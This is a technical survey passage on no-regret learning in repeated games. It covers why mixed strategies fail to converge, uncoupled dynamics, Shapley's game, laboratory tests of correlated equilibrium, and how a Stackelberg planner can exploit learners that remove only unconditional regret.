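The convergence also depends on seeing the opponent's exact mix. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No-Regret Learning*, study two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed and whose players see only the actions drawn. They consider rules that respond only to the round number and the opponent's frequencies so far, and whose total regret grows no faster than √t against any opponent. They prove that the player's mix has a positive probability of never converging to equilibrium, even if the opponent plays the equilibrium mix in every round. The same result holds for rules that give extra weight to recent rounds.

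We can see why in exponential weights with η = 1/√t. If the mismatcher tosses a fair coin t times, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √t. Multiplying this difference by η gives the matcher log odds of about 1 or −1, so the matcher shows heads with probability of about 0.73 or 0.27. These swings are as large after a million rounds as after ten thousand. A rule that achieves √t regret has to react to differences of this size because they might come from a biased opponent, even though a fair coin keeps producing them too.

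A slower learner could avoid the swings. With η = t^(−0.6), the typical probability would be 0.60 or 0.40 after ten thousand rounds and 0.56 or 0.44 after a million, and against a fair coin it would converge to 1/2. Average regret would still vanish, but more slowly, so converging mixes conflict only with the best possible rate of regret.

Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that mixes also fail to converge when both players learn, but they prove it only for opponents whose frequencies have at least a certain amount of randomness. Their theorem does not cover regret matching, because that rule's probabilities depend on what the player actually earned. They leave rules for conditional regret to future work.

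### Why mixed equilibria are unstable

Zero-sum games are a special case, since one player's gain is the other's loss. For finite games in general, *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) shows that no mixed equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* under follow-the-regularised-leader rules in continuous time. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if players who start close enough to it stay close and eventually converge to it. Under these rules, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, and strict equilibria are always pure. Earlier work had shown that all strict equilibria are stable in this sense, so an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict.

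The proof uses the players' scores, the total payoffs that each action would have earned so far. How fast a player's scores grow depends on what the others are doing, not on the player's own scores. In matching pennies, the players' log odds can be plotted on a plane, with the matcher's on the horizontal axis and the mismatcher's on the vertical axis. Points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, and points on the same vertical line move up or down at the same speed. A small patch of starting points is therefore sheared, which changes its shape but not its area. A mixed equilibrium cannot attract every nearby path, because the patch around it would then have to shrink to a point.

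This argument does not apply to pure equilibria, because they lie infinitely far away in the plane of scores. If two drivers learn to keep left, left's lead over right grows without limit, and the patch moves towards infinity without changing area. But log odds of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, so the patch covers an ever smaller range of mixes.

In some equilibria, only some players mix, or players mix over only some of their actions. Flokas and colleagues reduce these to the previous case by restricting the game to the actions played in the equilibrium. The equilibrium then uses every action in the restricted game, so it cannot attract all nearby paths. They assume that every action outside the equilibrium would earn strictly less than those in it, which is true in almost all games.

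The theorem concerns current mixes, so it allows average frequencies to converge to a mixed equilibrium. It also allows particular paths to reach one. It does not cover optimistic rules, which use the previous round as well as the scores, or regret matching.

The result also doesn't cover rules that remove conditional regret. In Blum and Mansour's construction with one learner per action, the scores of the learner for action i grow in proportion to p(i), the player's own probability of using i. That probability depends on the player's own scores, so the step in the proof showing that volume stays constant no longer works. Mixed equilibria might also be unstable under these rules, but showing this would require a different proof.

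### Uncoupled rules

All the regret rules described so far are *uncoupled*, meaning that a player's behaviour depends on their own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. This makes a mixed equilibrium hard to find, because each player's probabilities must keep the other players indifferent and so depend on the others' payoffs.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) turns this into an impossibility theorem. One of its examples has three players arranged in a circle, with two actions each. Each player earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player. In the only Nash equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

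Now suppose that player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of differing from player 1. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must play one action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, while the other two players still choose evenly. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must keep player 1 at 0.524 once all three players have reached equilibrium. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 1 must also stay at 0.524 in the original game, where this is not an equilibrium.

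The same is true of any other probability close to 1/2. When the others are at 1/2, player 1 never corrects a small error of their own, and by symmetry neither do players 2 and 3. The matrix of responses in the linear approximation around the equilibrium therefore has zeros along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stable convergence requires all of them to have negative real parts, so that small deviations shrink, and this is impossible if they add up to zero. Play cycles in matching pennies for the same reason, since neither player's log odds respond to that player's own mix.

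The theorem holds however sensibly the players behave, but it requires their behaviour to be deterministic, to vary smoothly and to depend only on the current mixes. An optimistic rule can converge in matching pennies because it also depends on the previous round. The theorem does not apply to correlated equilibria, which uncoupled rules do reach. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process leading to it.

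### Finding equilibrium by random search

Randomness and a little memory are enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) describe a rule that uses only the last two rounds. If no player changed actions between those rounds and a player's own action was a best reply, that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. In any game with a pure equilibrium, the players eventually play one twice in a row by chance and then repeat it forever. No uncoupled rule of this kind that uses only the last round works in every game with a pure equilibrium.

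The search can be very slow. With twenty players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, all twenty must happen to play their part in it in two successive rounds, which takes about a trillion rounds on average. Faster uncoupled rules may exist for particular games, but Hart and Mas-Colell report in their 2012 overview that in some games every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players. Regret-based rules reach approximate correlated equilibria in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially.

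To reach a mixed equilibrium, the players search for a repeating block of K rounds. If the last K rounds repeat the K before them, each player checks whether their own action frequencies in the block are close to a best reply to the others' frequencies. Players who pass this check continue the pattern, and the rest choose actions at random. Average frequencies then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

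In matching pennies with K = 2, the players may settle on a block in which both show heads and then both show tails. Both pass the check, because any action is a best reply to an opponent who shows heads half the time. But the mismatcher loses every round, and would do better with almost any rule that removes regret.

Hart and Mas-Colell correct the joint distribution by having players occasionally repeat an action at random, which puts them out of step. To make the current mixes converge too, the players need to store a successful block. Once they find one, they stop searching and play its frequencies as independent mixes from then on. They are then at an approximate equilibrium in all three senses, but they can no longer react to anything. If the mismatcher later switched to showing heads every time, the matcher would keep tossing a coin and miss half the available wins.

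In regret testing, regret determines when a player searches for a new mix. Each player keeps one mix for a long stretch of rounds while occasionally trying other actions. If one of these actions earns clearly more than the mix, the player draws a new mix at random, and otherwise usually keeps the old one. A player needs no information about the opponents, not even that they exist. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) shows that rules of this type bring round-by-round behaviour arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game. Germano and Lugosi modify the procedure so that the mixes converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in general finite games with any number of players.

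Regret testing uses regret only to determine when a player abandons the current mix and picks a new one at random, whereas regret matching uses it to determine which actions become more likely. The freedom to pick any mix seems essential for convergence. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even just forbidding players to use their currently worst action would prevent convergence in the three-player circle. With two actions, a player who never uses the worse one always plays a best reply, and best replies cycle.

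### Shapley's game

Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium does not always leave players worse off. Lloyd Shapley introduced a game in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use it to study regret. The table shows the outcome for each pair of letters, with the row player's letters down the side. The winner earns 1, and a player who loses or ties earns 0.

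| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Tie | Row wins | Column wins |
| **B** | Column wins | Tie | Row wins |
| **C** | Row wins | Column wins | Tie |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose evenly at random, so they tie a third of the time and average 1/3 each. If a mediator instead chose evenly among the six combinations that are not ties, each would average 1/2. A row player told to play A would know that the column player had been told B or C with equal probability. Playing A or playing B would win half the time, and playing C would never win. By symmetry, the same holds for every other recommendation, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

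The inequalities for conditional regret determine the complete set of correlated equilibria. Writing ψ(AB) for the probability that the row player chooses A and the column player B, six of them form a circle:

$$\psi(AC)\le\psi(AB)\le\psi(CB)\le\psi(CA)\le\psi(BA)\le\psi(BC)\le\psi(AC).$$

All six combinations without a tie must therefore be equally likely. The other six inequalities require each tie to be no more likely than any of those six. Both players then earn the same average payoff, which ranges from 1/3 when each tie is as likely as each other combination to 1/2 when ties never occur. So if all conditional regret vanishes, both players do at least as well as at the Nash equilibrium.

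Removing only unconditional regret also guarantees each player at least 1/3, because some letter always wins against at least a third of the opponent's past choices. But it allows unequal outcomes. Suppose each combination that the row player wins occurred in 2/9 of past rounds, and each that the column player wins occurred in 1/9. The row player averages 2/3 and the column player 1/3. Both chose every letter equally often, so no fixed letter would have earned either of them more than 1/3, and neither has unconditional regret. But when the column player chose B, the row player chose A twice as often as C, so the column player would have won more often with C in those rounds.

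Regret matching chooses only actions with positive unconditional regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that under this and other such rules, the average frequencies here will, with probability 1, either converge to the Nash equilibrium or circle forever around a hexagon called the Shapley polygon. In continuous fictitious play, almost every path leads to the hexagon.

On the hexagon, the players move through the six combinations in the order AB, AC, BC, BA, CA, CB. The loser switches to a better reply only once the accumulated record makes it worthwhile, which takes longer as the record grows. If each stay at a combination is λ times as long as the last, the point at which a player becomes indifferent between two letters gives λ³ = λ² + 1, or λ ≈ 1.47. Each letter's share of a player's choices swings between about 13 and 59 per cent. The two players' average payoffs always add up to 1, and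 each swings between 0.41 and 0.59.

Both players get higher payoffs on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium, and neither has positive unconditional regret. But just before the column player leaves AB, the row player has a conditional regret of about 0.08 for having played C rather than A, because CB has been more common than CA. Each player's largest conditional regret stays above 0.05 throughout the cycle, so players who remove conditional regret cannot stay on the cycle.

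Unconditional regret matching cannot reach the correlated equilibrium that pays 1/2, either. In that equilibrium, both players do better than any fixed letter by 1/6, so their largest regret is −1/6, but regret matching drives the largest regret to exactly zero. Rules for conditional regret can come closer to this equilibrium, but their guarantee does not favor it over other correlated equilibria, including the Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell do not expect regret matching with inertia to converge to a Nash equilibrium unless the game has a strict pure Nash equilibrium or only one correlated equilibrium, and Shapley's game has neither.

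### Correlated play in the laboratory

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who see their regrets learn to correlate their actions without a mediator. They recruited 274 subjects for 24 online sessions. After practice, each subject played eight games of 50 rounds, changing partners only between games.

Some sessions used Chicken, a two-action game in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other gives way. Others used a three-action game from Moulin and Vial that resembles Shapley's. In this second game, neither player earns anything from a tie, and otherwise one earns 200 points and the other 100. The only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose independently among the three actions with equal probability, which gives each an average of 100 points. An even mixture of the six combinations without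 ties is a correlated equilibrium and gives each an average of 150.

The screen showed a bar for each action. In the "counterfactual" treatment, the bars compared what the current action had earned with what each alternative would have earned in the same rounds. This is conditional regret, except that Friedman and colleagues divided by the number of rounds in which the subject had used the current action, instead of by the total number of rounds. In the "average" treatment, each bar showed what the subject had earned when using that action. Half of the treatments also showed the subject's own payoff table and the partner's choices.

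The experiment therefore compared conditional regret with a simple payoff history, not with unconditional regret. It could not have distinguished the two regrets anyway, because Chicken has only two actions.

In the three-action game, play was clearly correlated. Over the last 30 rounds, the players tied in 15 or 16 per cent of rounds with counterfactual bars and 21 or 22 per cent with average bars. Independent play would produce ties in about 33 per cent. Payoffs averaged between roughly 117 and 128 points, well above the Nash payoff. The pooled frequencies in all four treatments satisfy every inequality for a correlated equilibrium, but this test is not very demanding in this game. Any record spread evenly over the six combinations that aren't ties passes, as long as ties are less common than each of them.

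Individual pairs were less consistent. With counterfactual bars and little other information, 43 per cent of pairs had average payoffs in the region that correlated equilibria can produce, and with average bars only 20 per cent did. Friedman and colleagues compare these figures with the 11 per cent of all feasible payoffs that lie in this region. But players who chose evenly and independently would average about 100 each, which is at the corner of the region. Some of these pairs would land inside it by luck, so the low frequency of ties is better evidence.

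The results for Chicken show why pooled data can mislead. With counterfactual bars and little information, one player was aggressive and the other gave way in 85 per cent of rounds, so the pooled frequencies look strongly correlated. But most pairs had settled on one of the two pure equilibria, where a player learns nothing new about the partner's action from their own. Different pairs settled on different equilibria, which produces the correlation when their data are pooled. With more information, many pairs cooperated instead. Both players gave way in 58 per cent of rounds with counterfactual bars, although each could have gained in the short run by being aggressive.

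Friedman and colleagues also estimated how individuals responded to the bars. In nearly all treatments, subjects were more likely to switch to an action the better it looked. Their choices also depended on how far an action fell below the current one, which has no effect in regret matching. In the three-action game, subjects showed hardly any inertia. When Friedman and colleagues simulated 400 rounds between players with these estimated responses and counterfactual bars, 88 per cent of pairs reached correlated-equilibrium payoffs, about twice the share in the laboratory.

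## What happens when only one player minimises regret?

A learner with a universal guarantee earns, on average, at least what their best mixed strategy guarantees in a single round, whatever the others do. But regret is calculated with the others' play held fixed, and an opponent who knows how the learner reacts can choose their play to their own advantage. How much this opponent, the *planner*, can gain depends on which kind of regret the learner removes.

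### The Stackelberg value

The benchmark for a planner is the *Stackelberg value* V, the most a player can earn on average by committing to a pure or mixed action, if the other player then best-replies and breaks ties in the committed player's favour. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who modelled a dominant firm that moves before its rival. In this example, the planner chooses the row, and each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

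| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always earns the planner one point more than Down, so if both players choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is (Up, Left), where each earns 1. If both players remove their regret, whether conditional or unconditional, they end up there.

A planner who commits to Down makes Right the learner's best reply and earns 2. An even mix of Up and Down is better, because it leaves the learner indifferent between Left and Right, and the planner averages 2.5 if the learner chooses Right. With any higher probability of Up, the learner would prefer Left, so V is 2.5. The planner then has an unconditional regret of 0.5, because always playing Up against Right would have earned 3. That regret doesn't account for the learner's response, and a planner who acted on it would go back to earning 1.

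Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, by repeating a slightly adjusted mix, a planner can get as close as they like to V against any learner whose unconditional regret vanishes. Suppose the planner plays Up with probability 0.49. The learner then earns 0.51 on average from Right and 0.49 from Left, so each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's expected total regret for Right. The share of rounds in which the learner plays Left must therefore go to zero, and the planner's average payoff approaches 2.49. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated actions, because otherwise the planner might be unable to break a tie in favour of the reply they want.

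### The limit without swap regret

If the learner has no swap regret, the planner cannot earn more than V per round in the long run, however they vary their play. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner chose b, the planner played their actions with some frequencies α. The learner has no conditional regret for b, so b was a best reply to α. The planner's average payoff over those rounds is therefore what they would have earned by committing to α and receiving the reply b, which is at most V by definition. The same is true of every other group, so the overall average is at most V.

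A real learner has a little regret left after any finite number of rounds. Hartline shows that if swap regret is r per round, the planner earns at most V + Cr, where C depends only on the game and can be large. Suppose the planner earns 1 when they play Up and the learner plays Left, the learner earns 0.01 for playing Right against Up, and all other payoffs are zero. V is zero, because the learner prefers Right whenever the planner might play Up. But a learner with a swap regret of 0.005 can play Left throughout while the planner plays Up half the time and averages 0.5. To reduce the planner's average to 0.05, the learner's regret must fall to a tenth of its previous level, which takes a hundred times as many rounds if regret shrinks like 1/√T.

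Deng and colleagues identify two cases in which removing unconditional regret gives the same protection. The first is when the learner has only two actions, because the two kinds of regret are then equivalent. The second is when the game is constant-sum, because a learner without unconditional regret gets at least the value of the game, so the planner gets no more than V.

In a zero-sum game, the planner's total gain above the game's value cannot exceed the learner's total regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs plans that make follow-the-regularised-leader rules incur regret of the same order as their upper bound. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), the simple plan of best-replying to the learner's current mix in every round falls short of the best possible plan's total by no more than the learner's regret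 bound.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

In other games, a planner can do much better than V against common rules for removing unconditional regret. Deng and colleagues prove this for *mean-based* rules, which give almost no probability to an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights is one such rule. Unconditional regret matching behaves the same way once regrets are small, because it then uses only near-best replies to past play.

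In the example, the learner has three actions. The version below has a fixed payoff of 0.1 in the top left cell, where the original uses a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom against Right. But if they commit to playing Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner's best reply is Mid, which loses the planner 2. If the probability is 1/2 or less, the planner averages at most zero against every reply, so V is zero.

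Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always plays the action that would have earned it the highest total so far.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550 and Right after that. Mid is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but its low payoffs in the first half keep its total behind until the last round. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. A learner using exponential weights switches more gradually, but the planner still averages about 0.89 if the rule is tuned for a game of a million rounds.

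The learner gains 50 points from Left in the first half, loses them by round 550, and earns nothing afterwards. No fixed action would have beaten this final total of zero, so the learner has no unconditional regret. The conditional regret for having played Right rather than Mid is 0.45, because Mid would have earned one more point in each of those 450 rounds. A learner who tracked conditional regret would have noticed this soon after switching to Right, because the calculation leaves out the rounds in which they played Left. They would then have moved to Mid, and the planner would have started losing 2 points a round.

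The learner loses little from the manipulation in this game. They also earn zero at the Stackelberg mix, and could have earned at most 0.1 a round if the planner had settled for Top.

### Finding a good plan

The planner in the example needs to know the learner's payoffs and the length of the game, but not the learner's exact rule, because the same plan works against any mean-based learner. Finding the best plan is harder. Deng and colleagues describe it as a steering problem in which the learner's position is the total payoff each of their actions would have earned so far, and each of the planner's moves shifts that position.

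Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every game, even approximately, unless P = NP. For any mean-based learning rule that reacts quickly enough to differences in total payoff, there are games in which an efficient planner falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, even if the planner can mix. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so the result does not protect a learner in a game as small as the one above.

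A planner who does not know the learner's payoffs has to find the Stackelberg mix by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games where this takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based rule. Such a learner responds to the whole record, so each experiment has to outweigh all the earlier ones, which multiplies the length of the game by a constant factor each time. In the same games, a planner can find the mix efficiently against a learner without swap regret. So although removing swap regret stops the planner from exceeding V, it can also make V easier to reach.

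### Which rules resist manipulation?

Researchers call a learning rule *non-manipulable* if, in the long run, a planner can do no better than repeat one pure or mixed action. Rules without swap regret have this property. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that, conversely, any non-manipulable rule without unconditional regret also has no swap regret. Hartline notes that in games with private information or several moves, the learner needs a stronger condition than having no swap regret.

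A learner need not do best by removing swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study the *menu* of a rule, the set of long-run joint distributions that a planner can bring about against it. All rules without swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every rule without unconditional regret contains it. They also prove that no other rule can match a rule without swap regret against every possible planner and clearly beat it against some. Exponential weights can be beaten in this way in some games, but infinitely many rules cannot. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner is manipulable. If the learner has some idea of what the planner wants, they suggest starting with the smallest menu and adding outcomes that would be good for both.

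In auctions, a seller can manipulate a mean-based buyer and extract the buyer's entire surplus, according to a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that Hartline recounts. Zhao (2026) shows in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* that a bidder can prevent this by applying a suitable no-regret rule to strategies expressed in terms of quantiles. The seller then earns no more than the revenue of the best one-round auction. Because auctions have special structure, the bidder doesn't need the general methods for minimising swap regret.

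Limiting the planner to V is less useful if the planner can raise V by learning about the other player. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2025) considers a firm that delegates its decisions to an algorithm and deals repeatedly with a platform. Many standard algorithms learn efficiently when the platform's policy is fixed, but if the policy adapts, they may reveal the firm's private information, which the platform can use to set terms that leave the firm with less.

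The protection can also fail when a planner faces several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 for matching the planner's choice of 0 or 1, and the planner earns 1 when the learners differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction, so neither has lasting swap regret. A planner who alternates between 0 and 1 keeps both learners close to 50–50, and they differ about half the time. If the planner tosses a fair coin instead, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both learners towards the same choice, so they agree more often. The planner then earns only about 0.01 less per round, but the gap does not vanish, and no other fixed mix does as well as alternating.

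Collina and colleagues construct rules that solve this problem if all the learners adopt them. The learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round. No efficient rules can do the same in general unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently. A learner who detects that another has departed from the rules can switch to Blum and Mansour's rule and still avoid swap regret.

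A player's payoff depends on how fast its algorithm learns as well as on which kind of regret it minimises. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated games of 1,000 rounds between exponential weights and Blum and Mansour's construction, which has no swap regret. In one game, the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different equilibria, each of which paid 1 to the player who preferred it and 0.1 to the other. Exponential weights averaged 0.70 and the construction averaged 0.36. The construction learns more slowly because it splits each round's payoffs among its copies, so the faster player settles on their preferred action first. When Xu and colleagues raised the construction's learning rate to compensate, the averages were almost equal. In random games with seven actions per player, they found cases where exponential weights earned about 0.1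 a round more than the construction against the same opponent, and cases where it earned about 0.1 less.

### Regret matching in a Stackelberg game

White and colleagues tested whether regret matching can find the Stackelberg outcome by itself. They used a single game with random payoffs between 0 and 1, in which the leader has ten actions and the follower has seven. The leader's best commitment is to play action 2 with probability 0.816 and action 3 otherwise, which makes the follower just willing to reply with action 2. The table gives the leader's action first in each pair.

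| Outcome | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg mix | 0.9681 | 0.7856 |
| Pure equilibrium (9,4) | 0.9502 | 0.6892 |
| Pure equilibrium (4,5) | 0.7952 | 0.9133 |
| Run "near" the Stackelberg outcome | 0.9460 | 0.7720 |

With White and colleagues' payoffs, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader mixes 4 and 9 and the follower mixes 4 and 5, although they state that it has none.

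In the first set of runs, the leader used unconditional regret matching and the follower best-replied to the leader's pure actions. Some runs reached a pure equilibrium, but in others neither player's regret vanished, and both kept mixing and earned poor payoffs. This doesn't contradict the universal guarantee, which requires the other players to choose without seeing the learner's current draw. The payoffs suggest how a leader could get stuck. The follower answers 6 with 6 and 7 with 7, but the leader's best reply to 6 is 7, and to 7 is 6. A leader who splits the rounds evenly between 6 and 7 averages a payoff of 0.52 and has a regret of 0.23 for not always having played 7.

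White and colleagues report a puzzling run that converged to (4,5) even though the follower's positive regret did not go to zero. Positive regret cannot last if play settles on an equilibrium, so either play had not settled or the run was too short for the effect of the early rounds to fade.

White and colleagues observed that every run ended at a pure equilibrium when the leader used conditional regret matching against the same kind of follower. The convergence theorem for this rule does not cover these runs either, because it applies when everyone uses the rule, and Cahn's extension excludes opponents who react fully to a single action. But if the follower sees each action before replying, the payoffs explain the result. Once the leader plays 4, the follower replies with 5, and no other action would have earned the leader more. The leader therefore has no positive regret for playing 4 and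 repeats it forever. The same is true of 9. The leader can reach 4 or 9 from any other action in one or two switches, so play ends at one of them with probability 1.

Against a follower who sees every draw, the leader could not have earned the Stackelberg payoff anyway. The follower would answer 2 with 6 and 3 with 1, and the leader would earn only 0.58 from the mix. The most the leader can get from such a follower is 0.9502, at (9,4).

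In the last set of runs, both players used conditional regret matching, so the theorem applies and the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Play usually reached a pure equilibrium, but in some runs it came near the Stackelberg outcome. That outcome is not a correlated equilibrium in this game, because the leader would gain slightly by always playing 2. The leader's largest conditional regret there is only about 0.0025 and the follower has none, so a long run could stay near it with very little regret. In the game with Up and Down, the planner's regret at the Stackelberg outcome is 0.5, so two regret matchers could not stay near it. Even in the favourable run, the leader earned slightly less than at (9,4).

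One random game is weak evidence of how often any of this happens, and White and colleagues describe the frequencies only in words such as "typically" and "generally". They expect the results to depend heavily on the game. They also did not test a leader who commits to a mixed strategy against a regret-minimising follower, the case Deng and colleagues' theorem covers. In this game, the leader could play action 3 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.184. The follower's action 2 would then earn at least 0.065 more than any other action, and the leader's average would approach 0.9666 against any follower whose unconditional regret vanishes.
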